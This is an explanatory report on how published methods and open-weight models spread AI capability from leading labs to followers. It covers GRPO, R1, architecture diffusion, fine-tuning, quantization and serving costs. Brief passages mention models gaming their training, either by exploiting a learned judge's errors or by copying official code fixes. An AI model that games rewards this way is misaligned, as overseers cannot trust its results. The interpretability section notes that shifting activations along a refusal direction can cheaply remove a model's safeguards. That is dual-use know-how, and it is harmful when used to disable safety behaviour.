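# Open publication and open-weight release as access to frontier AI progress

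## What are open publication, open weights and the AI frontier?

Open publication and open-weight release are the two main ways AI developers give their work away. A developer publishes openly when it describes its methods in papers and technical reports that anyone can read. It releases open weights when it posts the trained model as files that anyone can download and run. The developers of the strongest models keep these files private and sell use of the models as an online service.

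The AI frontier is the set of the most capable models publicly available at a given date; laboratories may hold stronger ones that they have not released. A follower is a developer that trains its own models but does not lead. A non-frontier actor is any company, institution or country without a frontier laboratory, whether or not it trains models. Open publication and open weights from other developers give these groups things they could not build themselves, or could build only later and at great cost. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

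### How developers make a language model

A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, generates text by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), selecting one, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. It computes these probabilities with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The weights start out random, and the model produces gibberish until training adjusts them. The trained weights hold most of what the model has learned. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion such numbers, or parameters, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

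The developer first chooses an architecture, the plan that fixes how many layers the network has and which numbers it multiplies together. Most current models are transformers. Their distinctive part is attention, a mechanism that works out how much each earlier word matters for the next one, so the model can link a pronoun to a noun forty words back. The developer then gathers text from across the internet, strips out duplicates and harmful material, and adjusts the mix of languages and subjects. Many developers say little publicly about how they do this.

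In pretraining, the developer feeds this collection through the network, which predicts each next token. An algorithm computes the loss L, a measure of how improbable the network rated the actual next token, and shifts every weight w slightly in the direction that lowers L. Each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. According to Bengio and colleagues, the run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

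Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Reinforcement learning also teaches models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which has greatly improved their performance on hard problems.

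A developer can repeat this second stage without repeating the first. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes its October 2026 model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, across hundreds of kinds of task. The score on the company's own test of long programming jobs rose from about 56 to 61 per cent. Anyone who has a model's weights can also continue training it from where its developer stopped. Distillation is a cheaper form of further training, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It works even when the stronger model is closed, because it requires only that model's outputs.

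### Training, running and the chips that do both

Training produces the weights. Running the model, called inference, uses them without changing them. Both require computing power, or compute. The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because the algorithm must also work backwards through the network to calculate corrections to the weights. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model from December 2026, is an example. TrustList's *Ergo launch*, an entry in a software directory, lists 1.1 trillion parameters, of which only 55 billion are active for any one token. Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small selector sends the token to 8 of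 256 blocks of weights, and every token also passes through one additional block. Producing a token therefore takes about 110 billion FLOP. If a developer trained a model of this shape on 20 trillion tokens (a figure chosen for illustration), the run would take 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion, or about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This large computation is done once, but the total compute needed to run the model grows with every user.

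The chips that do this arithmetic are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), a market that Nvidia dominates, along with designs such as Google's tensor processing units and Amazon's own chips. Memory is a limit as well as speed, because all the weights must fit in fast memory close to the processor, including those that a given token does not use. Ergo's files take up 2.22 terabytes at two bytes per weight, or 626 gigabytes in a compressed version that uses little more than half a byte per weight. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The compressed version therefore needs eight H100s just to hold the weights, with almost no memory left for the text being processed, and the full version needs 28.

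Anyone can download an open-weight model, but not everyone has the hardware to run the largest ones. Software is less of an obstacle. Amazon tuned its model Ergo for its own chips, but Ergo also works with SGLang and vLLM, the most popular free programs for serving open-weight models, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. The hardware limit shows in what people download. In figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, relayed by 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads to date among models of known size, and models above 100 billion for 1 per cent. (Downloads don't measure use, since one company may download a large model once and serve it to millions.) Developers can run short of hardware too. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers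 three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Chips are also the part of the business that governments can most easily restrict, through export controls, which forbid sending a good or technology abroad or require a licence for it.

### The routes from a leader to a follower

A follower can learn from a leader in four ways, which differ in what they transfer and in who can shut them off.

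| Route | What it carries | What it leaves out | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and technical reports | Ideas, architecture, training settings, sometimes code | Whatever the authors hold back, most often the data; the follower still has to pay for the training | The developer until publication, nobody afterwards |
| Downloadable weights | A working model to run, examine and train further | Usually the training data and the full training code | The developer until release; afterwards it can set licence terms but cannot recall copies |
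| Hosted access | The model's answers, for use, testing or distillation | The weights and the methods behind them | The provider, at every moment |
| Staff who change employer | Unwritten know-how: which ideas failed, how to keep a large run stable | Code, data and files, which belong to the old employer | The employee and both employers, within contract and trade-secret law |

Methods spread most widely through papers, a process known as method diffusion. A paper saves other developers the search for an idea that works, which can be the expensive part, but they still need their own data and chips to implement it. Open weights give them the trained model itself, but may reveal little about how the original developer made it.

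Hosted access means using a model on someone else's computers, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. It is the only one of the four that a leader can withdraw overnight. Copies of weights stay wherever people have saved them, though the main place to find them, Hugging Face, has an owner. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and that Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for it in September 2026.

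Staff movement is the hardest route to measure. A researcher who leaves without taking any documents will still remember what worked. Most of the evidence that this happens on any scale is press coverage. For example, Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites data on Google DeepMind's trouble keeping its most sought-after people. Such data count departures but don't show how much knowledge the departing staff took with them.

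### Release as a gradient

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels, using systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system. DeepMind's language model Gopher was an example.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps. OpenAI put out GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, and studied the potential for misuse in between.
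3. Hosted: the public can use the system through the developer's own interface and do little beyond typing requests. The image generator Midjourney worked this way.
4. Cloud or API: outside programmers can build on the system and sometimes adapt it, while the developer logs their activity and limits their use. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 on these terms.
5. Downloadable: users receive the weights, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data.
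6. Fully open: weights, data, code and documentation are all available, as with BLOOM, which more than a thousand researchers built together.

With each step, outsiders can study the system more closely and the developer has less control over it. Level two fits the scale awkwardly because it describes a timetable rather than an amount of access, and a developer can combine it with any later level. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it offered as a service in October 2026, promising the weights by 4 November. On 5 November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were available on Hugging Face.

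Solaiman treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can make at several of these levels. Gating works well for a hosted system, where the provider can revoke an account, but it is weak for downloadable files because a recipient can pass them on. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service first and release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

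In Solaiman's data up to 2022, language models with fewer than about 6 billion parameters tended to be open and larger ones closed. Size no longer separates open models from closed ones, since anyone can now download models with trillions of parameters, but the most capable models are still closed.

### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model is at the fifth level. People often call such models "open source", but in software that term means more. Open-source software comes with its source code, the human-readable text that programmers edit, so that anyone can understand and rebuild the program. Weights are closer to the finished program, because users can run and alter them but can't see what went into them.

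The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written a definition of open-source AI. It requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the model, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This information includes a full description of the training data, where it came from and how the developer selected and filtered it, with a list of the data that others can obtain and where to get it.

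The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not require developers to release the training data itself, some of which they may have no right to share. Its rationale is that training data is not equivalent to source code, because practitioners who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the data. Researchers and standards bodies still disagree about how much a developer should disclose.

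Few prominent releases meet even this requirement. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the data information that the definition requires. The comparison covered only prominent models, and more open ones exist. Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists others, including OLMo from the American institute Ai2 and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, with much but not all of their data public. These more open models are used mainly for research, and none is near the frontier.

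A follower that has only the weights can run the model, adapt it and build products on it, subject to any licence conditions. Without information about the training data, it cannot repeat the training or check what the model absorbed. The computer scientist James Landay raised the second problem with Scientific American, saying, "We might not know what's in there."

### The leading developers in December 2026

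The leading closed models come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (the GPT-6 Astra series) and Google (Gemini). The leading open-weight model is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives it 337 points on 3 December, against 368 for Fable 5.2, on an index that places models of different dates on one scale. A closed model had reached Kimi's level about three months before. The strongest American open-weight model is Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December and which scores 323. The other main Chinese developers of open-weight models are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Zhipu (GLM). In the United States, Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab also release weights, and Amazon (2026) tested Ergo against Meta's Muse Spark Open and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small, among other rivals. The main European developer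 is the French company Mistral, whose 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 became downloadable in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

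## How do published methods reach other developers, and how fast?

A new training method usually spreads in steps. Developers first learn that something works, often from a product launch with few details. A paper or technical report then describes how to do it. Research groups try it on small models, where a failed run is cheap, and some share code that others can reuse. Finally, another developer uses the method in its next large training run. Reasoning models went through most of these steps within two years.

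### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, against 12 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) attributed the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning. Its charts showed accuracy rising steadily with more compute, both in training and for each answer. OpenAI left out the algorithm, the training problems and the scoring rules. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing "competitive advantage" among its reasons.

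Competitors still learned from this that reinforcement learning improves a language model's performance, and that performance keeps improving as compute grows.

DeepSeek released R1 four months later, in January 2025, with downloadable weights and a paper on the method, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same AIME problems, against 79.2 for the December version of o1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent and o1 scored 75.7.

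DeepSeek built on earlier work, and developing such a method from nothing would take longer than four months. It had published the core algorithm in early 2024, before o1 appeared, and released the underlying base model that December. The algorithm is a simplified form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. Whether o1 prompted DeepSeek's project or only encouraged it is hard to tell from outside.

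### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

DeepSeek began with a base model and a set of questions whose answers a program could check, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running the model's code against tests. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers. Nobody had to write worked solutions or grade the reasoning. For these questions, DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as the judge because a model in training tends to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

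The algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's runs, and GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. The advantage A of answer i depends on its reward r:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If only the first of four answers in a group is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. GRPO then adjusts the model's weights to make the right answer's tokens more likely and the wrong answers' tokens less likely, in proportion to these advantages. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model keep training stable.

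If three of the four answers are right, each right answer gets only +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. A success on a hard question therefore counts for more than a success on an easy one. If all four are right, or all four wrong, the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the group. Developers need questions that their model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

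PPO uses a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained, to estimate how good each answer is. GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers instead, which saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's own comparison, on a 16 billion-parameter model, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO needed fewer resources and was easier to get right, which helps other developers copy it.

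DeepSeek first applied the method to its base model without any worked examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer and it checked its work more often, although DeepSeek had rewarded neither directly. Its answers also mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 further examples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and safety.

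### What DeepSeek disclosed and who used it

The first version of the R1 paper described the algorithm, the rewards and the order of the training stages. The revised text, which follows the version that Nature published in September 2025, adds learning rates, batch sizes and the number of questions of each type (26,000 in mathematics, for example), which other developers would otherwise have to find by trial and error. It also gives the settings for an experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, which needs far less hardware than R1.

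DeepSeek estimated that training R1-Zero and R1 and preparing the examples cost $294,000, for 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The estimate leaves out salaries, earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model that led the company to go further, and the training of the base model, DeepSeek-V3. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

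The paper describes the training questions and the software but doesn't include the full set of questions or the training code. A developer with its own base model could follow the method, but it had to collect the questions and build the checkers and the training system itself.

By mid-2026 large American companies were using versions of GRPO. Nvidia used one to train its open-weight model Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 16 answers per question (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). Microsoft's case is a better test of whether the method alone is enough, because the company trained its reasoning model from scratch, without learning from the outputs of other companies' models. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is its technical report on the model. According to reading notes on that report by jianyuh (2026), Microsoft found that standard GRPO let some updates grow so large that they destabilised training, and it added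 a second limit to stop them. To avoid wasting groups of answers on questions that are too easy or too hard, the system first generates 16 answers and goes on to the full 128 only if between 5 and 80 per cent of them are right.

The method was already public when Microsoft ran its largest reinforcement learning jobs, but a competitive result took more than nine times as many chips as DeepSeek had used. Microsoft's jobs used 4,096 chips to generate answers and 768 to update the weights, compared with DeepSeek's total of 512.

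### GPT-3, an earlier and slower case

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, traced how developers came to build models like OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI published its paper in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but held back the paper on it. The first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, which came 23 months after the original. EleutherAI had also tried but failed.

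| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute cost including trial runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The figures are rough (the range for GPT-3's final run is $5 million to $33 million), but the fall is large, and Cottier attributes much of it to better chips. Compute was the main obstacle for followers, then engineering expertise. Ideas were not a serious obstacle, since most were public. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published, another developer would have needed about six months (range: one to 18) to make the same discovery.

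Publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up the development of similar models more than donated compute or free software tools did. Google and DeepMind already had the people, data and chips, but they weren't convinced that such a model would be worth the money. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3's design attracted wide attention and adoption only after R1 had made the company famous, as Raschka points out.

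Replicating GPT-3 meant pretraining a large model from scratch. R1's method is applied to an existing model, which is probably the main reason it spread so much faster. Developers generally have to wait until their next pretraining run to adopt a new architecture.

### Methods in circulation in 2026

Attention mechanisms are a good example of how architectures spread. In ordinary attention, each new token draws on every earlier one, so the computation for a whole text grows with the square of its length. Moonshot's alternative, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token. Moonshot published KDA in late 2025 in *Kimi Linear*, as a refinement of Gated DeltaNet, an earlier public design.

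Moonshot tried KDA on a 48 billion-parameter model and then scaled it up to the 2.8 trillion-parameter Kimi K3, whose weights it released on 27 July 2026, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Zhipu, a direct competitor, used KDA in GLM-5.3-Flash, which APXML's *GLM-5.3 Flash* dates to 25 August, about ten months after Moonshot's paper. That model uses KDA in 34 of its 45 text layers and attention designs from DeepSeek in the other 11, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. By September, European academics had written a paper on extending KDA, *Complex KDA* (2026), using computing time on public supercomputers in Italy, Germany, Portugal and Spain.

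Moonshot also adopted methods from other developers. In November's K3.1 Pro, it replaced the attention in the 24 layers that did not use KDA with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small selector picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for each token to attend to. Kimi K3 already used LatentMoE, which compresses tokens before they reach the expert blocks. Raschka identifies it as essentially the design in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

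Developers in the United States and China have passed several methods back and forth more than once. Meta researchers proposed multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead. DeepSeek used it in DeepSeek-V3, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) cites both the Meta paper and DeepSeek for its version. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits others for several of the model's main components and also describes the company's own inventions.

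| Method | What it does | First published by | Also used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict several tokens ahead | Meta researchers | DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 Super |
| Muon | Replaces the usual rule for updating large blocks of weights | Keller Jordan and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4, Inkling |
| GRPO | Scores each answer against others to the same question | DeepSeek | Nemotron 3 Ultra, MAI-Thinking-1 |
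| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | Selects which earlier tokens to draw on | DeepSeek | Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Keeps a running summary of fixed size | Moonshot | GLM-5.3-Flash |
| LatentMoE | Compresses tokens before the expert blocks | Nvidia | Kimi K3 |

The American start-up Thinking Machines Lab used Muon to train Inkling and did a first round of fine-tuning on data from other companies' open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (Raschka, in *Inkling architecture benchmark notes*).

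Thinking Machines Lab also helped to spread on-policy distillation. DeepSeek and Nvidia both adopted the method in 2026, and both cite the lab's work on it. Each company trains separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then merges their skills into one model. The merged model (the student) writes an answer, and the relevant specialist (the teacher) scores every token. The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. This gives the student much more detailed feedback than GRPO, which has only one score for a whole answer. The teachers here are the developer's own models, unlike when a developer copies another company's closed model.

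Nvidia used the technique again in October, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) warns that some test scores peak within a few steps and then fall as training continues. Developers who read this can avoid a few failed runs.

Code spreads along with the papers. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on Hugging Face, lists six software repositories that Moonshot released under permissive licences, including its fast attention routines and the system used to train the model on computer tasks. Nvidia gives away training data and a reinforcement learning library, and *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a South Korean model, cites both.

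All these examples come from developers that publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now disclose so little about their training that outsiders can't tell how much they take from Chinese papers.

### What a paper leaves behind

Data is the most obvious gap. A short description can represent a lot of labour, as Microsoft's work on programming shows. According to jianyuh, the company began with 4.87 million proposed code changes from public projects and kept roughly 270,000 (about 5.5 per cent) as reliable training tasks. It had to delete the later history of each project because models had learned to look up the official fix and copy it. Another developer can read about this in an afternoon but still has to build its own collection.

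Even a disclosed data mixture can mislead developers. Microsoft compared a mixture heavy in science with one heavy in code. The science mixture performed better on small models, but the code mixture overtook it at about 23 billion parameters. A laboratory that could test only small models would have chosen the worse mixture for large ones.

Some methods have faults that show up only at scale. ByteDance researchers published Hyper-Connections, which replaces the single stream of numbers running through a network with several parallel streams and mixes them at every layer. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. If each mixing step enlarges the signal by 5 per cent, 60 layers enlarge it almost 19-fold. DeepSeek fixed this by making the mixing weights non-negative and forcing every row and column to add up to 1, so that mixing redistributes the signal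 without amplifying it. Zhipu was able to use the fix in GLM-5.3-Flash without paying for the failed runs only because DeepSeek chose to publish its findings.

Engineering skill is harder to write down. Cottier roughly estimated that, with a compute budget of about $10 million, a developer could have replicated GPT-3 with around four people who had a combined two years of full-time experience training large models. With $2 million, the developer could not have afforded many mistakes, so it would have needed skills and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had.

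Other developers also can't tell how much of a leader's gain a published method will bring them. Moonshot estimated that training Kimi K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, the company gave that single figure for the combined effect of two published changes to the architecture, along with a sparser mixture of experts and better training and data recipes. A developer who adopts only the architecture therefore can't tell how much of the gain to expect.

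### Who gains most from a shared method

Suppose a published method halves the compute needed for any given result. A developer with half the leader's compute can now train a model as good as the leader's last one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this the access effect. The leader can use the method too, and with the same compute as before it can train a model that would previously have taken twice as much. The paper calls this the performance effect. The smaller developer reaches the old frontier just as the leader moves beyond it, and the leader still has twice the compute.

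This assumes that the method helps everyone equally. Microsoft measures a method's benefit as an efficiency gain, which is the compute the old method would need to match the new result, divided by the compute the new method used. If the gain is the same at every scale, publication doesn't change developers' relative positions. Suppose instead that the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^−0.05 under the old method and as C^−0.06 under the new one, where C is compute (the exponents are invented for illustration). The gain is then C^0.2, or about 4 for a developer with 1,000 units of compute and about 16 for one with a million. The larger developer has 1,000 times the compute of the smaller, but once both use the new method, its advantage is equivalent to having about 4,000 times the compute under the old one.

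Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that much algorithmic progress has brought larger gains at larger scale. They estimate that developers that kept scaling up at the compute frontier became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers gained far less, closer to the pace of hardware improvement. Two changes mattered especially at large scale: the move from an older design, the LSTM, to transformers, and better rules for dividing compute between model size and data.

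Researchers have disagreed about whether algorithmic progress favours large models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted statistical models to published results and found that changes in scaling exponents had contributed almost nothing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that progress so far has been strongly biased towards large scales. Microsoft's practice fits the later view, since it tests each proposed change on a range of model sizes to weed out improvements that work only on small ones.

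Finding a method can take much less compute than exploiting it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. A developer limited to either eight H100 chips or the compute that trained GPT-2 in 2019 could still have developed half of them. Among the innovations that used significant resources, requirements roughly doubled each year. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

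Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to hinder discovery too, because a developer that cannot train large models may never learn that an idea works at that scale. Barnett's figure of one half counts innovations without weighting them by how much they helped, so they could both be right. Muon fits both accounts. Jordan and colleagues developed it on small models in 2024, and a year later Moonshot, which had the chips to train large models, established that it works on those too.

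## What does a developer gain by downloading a model's weights?

A developer that downloads a model's weights gets a model that someone else has already paid to train. Anyone with enough hardware can use the weights at once, whereas a published method helps only developers that can afford to train with it. Uses of the weights range from answering questions on a phone to training another model.

### Running the model privately

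A company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its documents or its customers' questions to anyone else. It can also keep the same version for years, whereas the provider of a hosted model can change it, retire it or close the customer's account. Small models don't need a network connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who have no signal but can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the handset.

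Customers without their own chips benefit too, because several firms can host the same open-weight model and compete on price. These customers can also switch hosts and keep the same model, although each host sees the data that passes through it.

Whoever runs the model takes on work that a closed model's provider would otherwise do. Nvidia (2026) makes users responsible for adding guardrails before they deploy Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to its listing of the model. Mozilla says closed providers' standard services include security certification and compliance with American health-privacy law.

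### Fine-tuning and further training

Developers can also train the model further on their own examples, such as a law firm's past contracts. Training takes much more memory than running the model. The training code for Ai2's Olmo models, described in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), keeps a master copy of every weight at 32 bits, even when the chips do much of the arithmetic on 8-bit copies. At 4 bytes per weight, a master copy of Kimi K3 would take up 11.2 terabytes, about seven times the size of the download. Adam, a common rule for updating weights, stores two more numbers for each weight. At the same precision, that brings the total to 33.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 117 Nvidia B300 chips.

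Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this cost. The developer freezes each original block of weights W and trains two thin blocks, B and A, whose product it adds to the original:

W′ = W + BA

A square block 7,168 numbers wide, the width of Kimi K3's attention layers, holds 51.4 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 229,376 weights, or 0.45 per cent as many. The developer still has to load the whole model, but needs master copies and Adam's extra numbers only for B and A. The result is a small file, called an adapter, that other people can apply to their own copy of the model.

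An adapter works well for changing a model's style or teaching it a narrow task. To teach a model a language or field barely covered in its original training data, developers usually continue pretraining it on billions of tokens of new text. This still takes far less compute than training a model from scratch. Training DeepSeek-V3 on another 100 billion tokens, for example, would take about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the compute used in its original pretraining.

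The main risk of training a downloaded model on new text is forgetting. As the weights change to fit that text, the model can get worse at things it did well before. The usual remedy is to mix in some of the original training data, but outside developers seldom have that data and must approximate it with public text.

### Compressing the files

Quantization shrinks a model by rounding its weights so each takes up fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so small groups of weights share a scaling factor that scales those values to the group's range.

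*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that reducing the expert blocks of a South Korean model from 8 bits to 4 cut the memory needed to run it from 646 to 370 gigabytes. The model's average score on eleven tests fell from 78.95 to 78.19. Its scores on the two mathematics tests each fell by about 2.5 points, while its score on one of the two programming tests rose by 1.2.

According to the model card, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot simulated 4-bit rounding during post-training, from supervised fine-tuning onwards, so that the model learned to work with rounded weights. Within two weeks of the release, outsiders had compressed the weights further, to about 2.5 bits each, in a version on Hugging Face called *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*. Moonshot had not trained the model to tolerate that much rounding, so users should test how much quality the compressed version loses before relying on it.

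Other researchers rewrite the software along with the weight files. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) combines rounding with sparsity, which sets some weights to zero so that the chip can skip them. The researchers tested this method on Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, using eight Nvidia B200 chips. Nobody could do this through an API, because it requires changing the weights.

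### Looking inside and training smaller models

A user of a hosted model sees its answers. Someone with the weights can also record the numbers, called activations, that pass through every layer while the model works. Suppose researchers want to know how a model decides to refuse a request. They run it on many requests that it refuses and many that it answers, average the activations at one layer for each group, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction v. They then change the activations h as the model writes:

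h′ = h + αv

If adding a direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones, then the direction helps cause refusals. The same experiment can also remove a model's safeguards with little compute.

Having a model's weights also makes it more useful as a teacher for training other models. At every step, Kimi K3 computes a probability for each of about 160,000 possible tokens. A hosted service typically returns the chosen text and at most a few of these probabilities, while someone with the weights can read them all. On-policy distillation depends on these probabilities because the teacher must score every token.

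Developers limited to small models can get better results by training them on examples from a larger model they have downloaded than by repeating the larger model's training method. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples prepared with R1, and the resulting model solved 72.6 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model of the same size, that model solved 47 per cent.

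American developers use Chinese models in this way. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* gives Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as an example.

### What it costs to run Kimi K3

At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, but the download is 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Part of the difference comes from the model's format, MXFP4, which adds a shared 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights. This brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight, or about 1.49 terabytes. Moonshot presumably stored some parts of the model at higher precision, which would account for the rest.

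The difference affects which server a developer needs. The table uses memory sizes and prices from *nvidia b300*, a guide by Runpod, which rents out chips. The prices are for Runpod's more expensive service on 4 November 2026.

| Server with eight chips | Total memory | Free after loading the download (1,560 GB) | Free after loading a 2.5-bit version (about 875 GB) | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
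| H200 | 1,128 GB | Does not fit | 253 GB | $1,016 |
| B200 | 1,440 GB | Does not fit | 565 GB | $1,534 |
| B300 | 2,304 GB | 744 GB | 1,429 GB | $1,726 |

Kimi K3 needs a B300 server, although by the simple estimate of 1.4 terabytes it would just fit in a B200 server. Nvidia tested it on eight GB300 chips, which are closely related to the B300.

The developer needs the free memory to serve users. For each conversation, the model stores numbers about the earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process them again. In 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers this record has a fixed size, and in the other 24 it grows with every token. Assuming that each of those 24 layers stores 512 two-byte numbers per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does for its main record, a token takes up about 25 kilobytes. A conversation at the model's limit of about a million tokens takes up 26 gigabytes.

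By that estimate, 744 gigabytes would hold 28 such conversations. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists the chip's memory as 268 gigabytes, not 288, which would reduce the number to 22. The serving software also needs working memory, so the real number is lower still. Most conversations are far shorter than a million tokens, and a server can hold many more of those. When memory runs out, the server has to pause some users or move their records to slower memory.

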